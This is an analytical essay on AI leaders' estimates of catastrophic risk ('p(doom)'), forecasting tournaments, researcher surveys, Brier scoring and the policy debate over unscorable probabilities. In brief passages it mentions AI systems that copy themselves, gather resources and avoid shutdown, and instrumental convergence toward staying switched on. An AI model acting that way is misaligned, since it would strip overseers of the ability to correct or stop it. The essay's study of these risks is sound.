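Amodei's figure has barely moved in three years. At a business conference in Utah in July 2023, a journalist asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. He said he thought things would probably go really well, but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). That October, he told Logan Bartlett, a software investor, that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation was between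 10% and 25% (The Logan Bartlett Show, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*). His estimate included misuse of AI by people and states, and conflict between them over it, as well as AI that escapes control.

Later accounts often narrow this to extinction. A mid-2025 Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, gave his range as 10% to 25%, then said AI's makers see a one in ten, maybe one in five, chance that it wipes out our species.

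The 25% that Dario Amodei gave in Washington in September 2025 is the top of his earlier range, so it need not be an increase. According to Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* (2025), he had just said of p(doom), "I really hate that term", and he gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well". Those two numbers leave no probability for outcomes in between, so he seems to have been dividing the future roughly into good and bad. In the same conversation he discussed mass unemployment and a tax on AI companies, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, so someone in the room could reasonably have thought that "badly" included economic collapse.

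By June 2026 he had returned to the full range, reaffirming a 10% to 25% chance of civilisational collapse, according to a summary published with the transcript of his Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

His advice changed a great deal over the same period. In 2023 he said that people shouldn't "freak out about" the long-term risks, because they were "not going to happen tomorrow". In an essay in January 2026, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought a security official might call that the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". In another essay, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI.

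Amodei reaffirmed his old p(doom) in June and called for a slowdown in September. He had come to think the danger was close, but his p(doom) didn't specify a time period, so it could stay the same however close the danger got. A senator who had followed only that number would have concluded that little had changed between 2023 and 2026.

An estimate that stays the same through three years of rapid progress is also a little odd. People who reason well can't predict whether new evidence will raise or lower their estimate, since if they could, they would change it at once. But they should expect it to change. Amodei's range is wide enough that his real estimate could have risen from 10% to 25% without leaving it. Or he may be repeating a figure he worked out in 2023. Nothing he has said in public shows which explanation is right.

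### Altman, Musk, Bengio and Pichai

Altman's language has softened the most. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a February 2023 essay for OpenAI, he wrote that the company would operate as if the risks were existential, and acknowledged that some people in the field considered them fictitious. In a June 2025 essay, he described the industry as "building a brain for the world" and treated safety as one of several problems to solve along the way. That October, he called the risk of doom "big enough to take seriously".

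These statements don't strictly conflict. A 2% risk can be the greatest threat to humanity if every other threat is smaller. A decade's experience with language models, which learn from human writing and mostly follow instructions, could also have reassured an honest person who imagined something more alien in 2015. But Altman also went from writing a personal blog to running one of the most valuable companies in the world. He gave no number either time, so we can't tell how much his beliefs changed and how much he only changed the way he talks about them. Hassabis's consistency is hard to judge for the same reason, because he says only that the risk is above zero, which fits any estimate except zero.

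Musk, by contrast, keeps his number between 10% and 20% but changes the event it refers to, from the end of humanity to AI going bad to annihilation. At the launch of his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he gave no number. He said AI would most likely be good, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

Bengio has used probabilities in two ways. In July 2023 he explained how he reached an estimate of about 20%. In October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance was unacceptable. He was arguing that policy shouldn't depend on which figure is right, so it would be a mistake to list the two statements as a fall from 20% to 1%. He issued another extinction warning in May 2026 (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*).

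Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He reasoned that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. Unlike most of the others, he was separating the danger if nobody responds from the danger after people respond. A journalist could have quoted him accurately and made him sound like either an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which half of the answer they used.

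### What different audiences hear

If executives exaggerated the danger to impress investors or win favourable laws, they should have given some audiences higher figures than others. The numbers show little sign of this. Amodei gave overlapping ranges to business executives, a venture investor's listeners and Bloomberg's viewers, and gave a policy audience in Washington the top of the same range. Musk said much the same to financiers in Riyadh as to Rogan's audience. But a few statements per person is a small sample, and all of them were made in public, where executives who expect reporters to be listening have good reason to be consistent.

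The tone varies more, and senators seem to have heard a milder version than investors did. In January 2023 Altman told an audience of start-up investors that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's sentence from 2015 back to him and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in reply, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that he still hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", but he did not mention extinction.

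Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, so he was hardly hiding his view from Congress. He may have thought the subject would sound absurd in a hearing, or he may have followed the senator's lead. But these two statements, the softer of which he made to lawmakers, come closest of any in the table to tailoring a message to its audience.

Amodei did something similar that summer. At the conference in Utah, he sorted the risks into short, medium and long term and gave a percentage chance of things going wrong. He used the same three tiers when he testified to a Senate subcommittee fifteen days later. His prepared testimony concentrated on medium-term risks, especially the use of AI to make biological weapons, and gave no percentage for long-term ones. This may also have an innocent explanation, since a legislator can do more about a danger two or three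 years away than about a more distant one.

Coxon wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. The Stochastic Parrot's *We Asked Nine AI Models If They Want to Kill Everyone* (2026) quotes the post. If he is right, the probabilities insiders give in public are lower than the ones they believe, whereas the usual complaint is that they exaggerate the danger.

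Several statements from that week support him. The Next Web reported that an Anthropic spokesperson described AI as bringing enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, which was far milder than Hubinger's post. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who had interviewed Coxon, said on TPT, a Minnesota public television station, that Coxon's colleagues might have been expected to distance themselves from him, but Hubinger had backed him instead. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "more than he disagreed", and the next day he gave an interview that CBS News published as *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* (2026). Amodei has an interest in presenting his own company as the honest one. Still, his accusation that the industry lied about the risks is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies only ever exaggerate them.

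Coxon's claim is still hearsay. He named no executives and repeated nothing that any of them had told him. He had worked in AI research for about three years, but only about four months of that was at Anthropic. People are also more likely to confide their fears to a colleague who shares them, so he may have heard an unrepresentative sample. Even someone who sincerely believes in a 10% chance of extinction might sound calm on television and frightened in private without having changed their estimate.

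Hinton is the only person in the table with a known gap between the figure he usually gives and the one he would reach alone. He gives the lower figure to the mass media, which is the direction Coxon described, but he disclosed the gap himself, and his reason was respect for other people's judgement. Hubinger's figure isn't evidence of a similar gap at Anthropic. He puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, which is consistent with his chief executive's 10% to 25% for a wider range of disasters.

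Private messages would be better evidence than anyone's recollection, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made a few public. In May 2015, three months after his blog post, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought it almost certainly couldn't, and that someone other than Google should therefore develop it first. He was about as worried in private as he had been in public. But this evidence covers only one man, eleven years ago, before he had an AI company to protect.

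## Whether surveys and forecasting tournaments show the estimates to be calibrated

Giving the same probability for years, to every audience, doesn't make it accurate. To judge how good someone's probabilities are, we normally need many predictions and their outcomes. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days to which she gives a 10% chance of rain, on about half of the days to which she gives 50%, and so on. A single forecast can't be calibrated or uncalibrated by itself, because a 10% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and dry weather.

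Calibration doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone wondering whether to take an umbrella. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. If *p* is the forecast, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for that forecast is

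(*p* − *o*)².

A forecaster's Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities she gave and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but says *p*, she expects to score

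*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating costs her (*p* − *q*)² on average, so her forecasts are no longer cheap talk, provided that somebody eventually works out the score.

### Scoring a forecast of extinction

If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance will have a Brier score of 0.01, and one who gave it 0.38% will have a score of about 0.00001. Both scores are excellent, since 0 is perfect. The first forecaster gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.62%, so survival favours the second by 0.9962 / 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then put just under 53% on the second being the better judge. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about thirty independent outcomes like this one, all ending in survival.

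Most of the public figures are closer together than that. Survival would favour 10% over 25% by only 1.2 to 1.

A catastrophe would be much more informative. The forecasters would score 0.81 and 0.99, and the evidence would favour the higher forecast by about 26 to 1. But if the catastrophe was extinction, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. Hubinger's ten-year deadline will give us some evidence by 2036, though ten years without a catastrophe would hardly refute "more than 10%".

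Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence. They have checked whether people who forecast ordinary questions accurately give high or low probabilities of extinction, and whether the two sides' estimates move closer together when they argue.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate past forecasts. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar subjects. A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within about two years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the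 study of superforecasters, doubted that forecasts much further ahead would be useful.

The participants worked through four stages, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The institute could not score forecasts about 2100 in 2022, so it offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave about 3%. Both medians are well below the 10% to 25% that AI leaders usually give. The headline figures in the institute's announcement, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, are for extinction from any cause, so they are easy to misquote as estimates for AI alone. Individual answers varied widely. Seven people answered zero, and the middle 90% of the remaining answers ranged from about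 one in a million to 37%.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is in general, in which case a person's p(doom) would partly reflect their temperament.

Months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In a reply to the announcement, one participant said he had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. He had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. Another participant doubted that anyone could settle such complicated questions in comment threads.

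The expert group was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to another reader, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the view of experts who were willing to spend months debating existential risk, and other experts might well have given a different figure.

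Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, gave an unflattering explanation for the lack of movement. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when the result is less likely to embarrass them. But someone who sincerely expects superintelligence to bring the danger decades from now would also make alarming forecasts only for the long term. Superforecasters who gave very low figures for 2100 also faced little risk of embarrassment, because the result was just as far away.

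### What the concerned and the sceptical disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with only 22 people and one subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven "concerned" and eleven "sceptical" participants spent eight weeks reading about the subject and discussing it in writing and on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the figures measure the disagreement but not how common each view is.

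At the start of the discussion, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion itself. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the groups, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

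Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of arrival, as in the formula from the first section, gives very roughly

0.20 / 0.88 = 23% and 0.0012 / 0.90 = 0.13%

for the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens next. The groups differed on how soon AI would go from powerful to far beyond humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

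Timing accounts for some of this disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, and counted a halving of the population or widespread misery as well as extinction, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. It is unclear how much of that agreement came from the longer period and how much from the broader list of disasters. For the forecasts to 2100, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the population under a million or the world economy tiny. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines would not have counted, although many people who state a p(doom) would include it.

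The disagreements about AI reflected a more general one about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as it was for large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defended the concerned group by arguing that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong even so, and that it is a bad sign if they fail to persuade people picked for their good judgement. This objection is fair against anyone who is certain of doom, but weaker against someone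 who says 10%, because a person can think the argument is probably wrong and still give it one chance in ten.

The organisers also asked what could change the participants' minds by 2030. One of the best questions was whether METR, the testing organisation, or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

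### How the short-term questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
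| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. But the four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because they had a common cause. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and anyone who got that wrong would get all four questions wrong.

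On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change. That rule would also predict human survival every year and would be wrong only in the year humanity died out.

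The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So neither a senator who dismisses a 10% estimate nor Hubinger can claim that the most accurate forecasters share his view. But only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and none was about anything resembling a takeover, so the comparison would probably have missed a modest relationship.

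Superforecasters' poor record on AI progress suggests that their extinction estimates are too low only if those estimates were low because they expected AI to progress slowly. The sceptics of 2023, most of them superforecasters, already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and raising that to 100% would only take their 0.12% risk estimate to about 0.13%. Their record casts more doubt on their date of 2450 for the end of human dominance. If they have misjudged that date as badly as they misjudged the Mathematical Olympiad, much of the danger they placed in later centuries belongs in this one.

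The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the same people answer each time, so the institute can track who changes their mind. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the survey of April and May 2026, found that superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's importance about twice as much as experts had over the previous nine months. Superforecasters had also become slightly more bullish than the experts, with a median date for AGI of 2047 compared with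 the experts' 2050.

Both groups still underestimated the pace of AI progress. Their median forecasts were that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached three hours and six minutes.

The next survey, in May and June, asked about something closer to p(doom), a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow through 2030 and AI remains a capable assistant, the median forecast was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental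 and physical work, it was 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years.

That last 10% partly supports an AI executive who gives the same figure, because it shows that the experts regard a world with very powerful AI as seriously dangerous. But they were asked about an event that would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, whereas Hubinger gives more than 10% to the death of everyone by 2036. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives less than half of Hubinger's probability to the much smaller disaster happening by 2050.

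Comparisons like this easily go wrong, and the institute has made a mistake itself. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), it contrasted the panel's overall estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributed to Amodei. Amodei had not mentioned extinction or a timeframe.

The same article introduced a set of risk forecasts made by AI models, which could answer such questions every day at little cost. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers still have to learn how far this success carries over to less ordinary ones. AI forecasters face the same problem with extinction as the superforecasters do, because a good record on elections and prices may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

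### Surveys of researchers and the wording of the question

Newspapers have more often quoted the opinion surveys that the research group AI Impacts conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents hadn't proved themselves as forecasters, and most spent minutes on the question, while participants in the 2023 forecasting study spent weeks. The surveys' advantage is their size. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

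One group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Another group was asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The two medians can't both be right for the field as a whole, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The 2022 survey had produced the same two medians, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke.

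The wording of the question affected dates even more. The 2023 respondents thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

Wording had its largest effect in a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. People who stated the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. A reader of the institute's announcement asked whether experts' high estimates came only from asking for percentages, which make people think of numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that most of the experts already had settled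 views and superforecasters were used to small probabilities. That explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, and if odds lowered the experts' answers by even a factor of ten, their 3% would become 0.3%.

Organisers can also misread their own questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, one question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge the matter rather than to state their own beliefs. Critics noticed the difference, and the institute revised its report.

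| Group and date | Median estimate | Outcome and period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | About 3% | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 |
| Sceptical group, end of 2023 study | 0.12% | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse, by 2100 |
| Concerned group, end of 2023 study | 20% | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse, by 2100 |
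| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | Extinction or permanent disempowerment; no period |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, by 2100 |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | 2% or 10%, depending on the pace of AI | Over 10% of people killed within five years, by 2100 |

The group whose estimate matches Amodei's 25% was 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk. They have thought about the question more than almost anyone, but most of them probably chose their careers because they were already worried.

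In a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the least concerned experts knew the least about the ideas behind the arguments for concern. Only 21% of all those surveyed had heard of one such idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means to them, such as resources and staying switched on. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not bother to learn them. Teaching the arguments to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts would help to show which explanation is right.

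Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask for a probability at all. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not. This contradicts the AI Impacts results less than it seems to, because a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance when asked about it but think first of disinformation or lost jobs when nobody has mentioned it.

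More recent surveys have asked what people want done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026) reported that most of the US national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. In the newest survey of AI researchers, published in November, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This may be more useful to a legislator than another median risk estimate, because the respondents' preferences reflect both how likely they think a disaster is and how harmful they think a delay would be. But a majority for slowing down doesn't show whether an estimate of 10% is accurate, since people who put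 the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could have given the same answer.

### Whether being right about AI progress makes leaders right about doom

AI leaders also make checkable predictions about AI progress, and recent ones have held up fairly well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. According to Todd, a listener would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

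Todd's most striking case is mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd has a stake in the comparison, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. But he also checked his own forecasts and found that he had underestimated progress too. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

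Individual leaders' records are patchier. Hinton and Amodei have each predicted the direction of change correctly but expected it too soon. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Five years later, radiologists were still reading nearly all scans. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By his account that soon became roughly true inside Anthropic, but it took longer elsewhere.

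A good record on capabilities is evidence about only one part of the first section's formula for doom figures, the chance that advanced AI arrives. People who dismissed Amodei in 2024 have reason to listen when he says that very powerful AI is close. But the 2023 study found that people who agree almost exactly about arrival can differ by a factor of more than a hundred about what follows, and no leader has a record of predicting what follows.

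AI leaders' forecasting records are also subject to a selection effect. People who bet on rapid progress in the 2010s now run the leading laboratories because progress was rapid, while those who bet against it mostly do other work. Such a group would look farsighted even if its members had only been lucky. Executives can also help make their predictions about capabilities come true by spending money on them. They have no similar influence over whether a catastrophe happens, except by preventing it, which would make their warnings look wrong.

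Forecasts of smaller disasters would be a better test. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a single event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come by 2035 as later. People who correctly predict when accidents like this occur, how they start and how quickly governments react would earn some trust about larger ones. If AI leaders published dated forecasts of this kind alongside their p(doom), the public could check them while there is still time to act on the results.

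## Whether a probability that cannot be scored should guide policy

Legislators have to vote on AI bills long before anyone can score a forecast of extinction. In July 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advised them to leave p(doom) estimates out of those decisions. They argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, because it sees a 10% risk of extinction, it must explain to everyone who loses by the decision where the 10% came from.

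Narayanan and Kapoor say that a probability estimate can come from past frequencies, a tested theory or subjective judgement. They argue that the first two are unavailable for human extinction caused by AI, and that subjective judgement is too unreliable to justify costly policies.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. Forecasters have proposed several reference classes for AI extinction, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of them helps us much in judging whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it, which is most of what we would need to know.

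A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Researchers have estimated how much computing AGI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain, but that has no bearing on whether people would lose control of it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive AI and uses the classification to produce rough p(doom) estimates. This is more systematic than a bare guess, but somebody still has to judge how likely each kind of survival is.

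That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the organisers' graph. In their written reasons, participants gave no quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster. They speculated, for example, that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

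### Why a good record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate of a rare risk. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another knows it too but never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over. His Brier score is barely worse, because exaggerating worsens it by at most 0.0001 a question on average, and he exaggerates only when the true probability is below 1%. They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a trillion questions before the better one had a 95% chance of having the better score.

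They go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a habit of overstating rare risks. The trillion comes from mixing the rare events with all the others. Suppose we look only at rare events, and the second forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent ones, none of which happened. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so we would already have good reason to doubt him. But nobody has a list of 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, so the objection holds for p(doom).

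Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. They mention reasons to expect underestimates too, but set those reasons aside because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

An error in the estimate would matter greatly, because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Yet people interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a probability about a thousand times lower, or roughly one in 7,000. They would rather drop the numbers, and they praised the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement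 for its bluntness, though they disagreed with it.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The most direct reply came a few weeks later from Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, she pointed out that many of the gravest risks have no clear reference class. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton compared forecasting their use today to predicting a US presidential election using only the results before 1804. Governments must still judge, without waiting for a theory, whether a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would make nuclear war more likely.

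Hickman also compared numerical forecasts with verbal ones. In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", while Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. This is good evidence that forecasters can track a developing crisis better with numbers than with phrases. It is weaker evidence for the usefulness of p(doom), because there have been many invasions and everyone found out within weeks who was right about this one.

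Hickman's best point is that people who refuse to give a number usually have one anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommended policies compatible with a range of risk estimates. Hickman asked how large the increase would be and which range they meant. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant to them, the answers differed widely. A legislator who hears that a risk is "negligible" can't tell whether that means one in a hundred or one in a million, and the right policy may depend on which it is.

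Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, also replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. He agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, adds that uncertainty makes delay tempting, "but delay carries its own risks". LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the government should keep its options open because there is a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years. That argument doesn't need an exact probability, although Hickman could fairly ask how likely something has to be before it counts as a real possibility.

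These replies show that ignorance doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, but not that 10% is a better estimate than 0.1%. The remaining dispute is over who has to prove their case when neither side can. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the government, as liberals usually do when someone's conduct affects mainly himself. But governments often put it on the company when its product could kill other people. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

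### Policies that work at any probability

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They define a speculative risk as one whose true size might be zero, and where further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, because no amount of observation is likely to tell us whether a nuclear war will happen.

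They also broadened their objection to cost-benefit analysis. A legislator would need to know the effects of each policy as well as the probability of disaster, and for some policies we don't even know whether the effect would be good or bad. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power.

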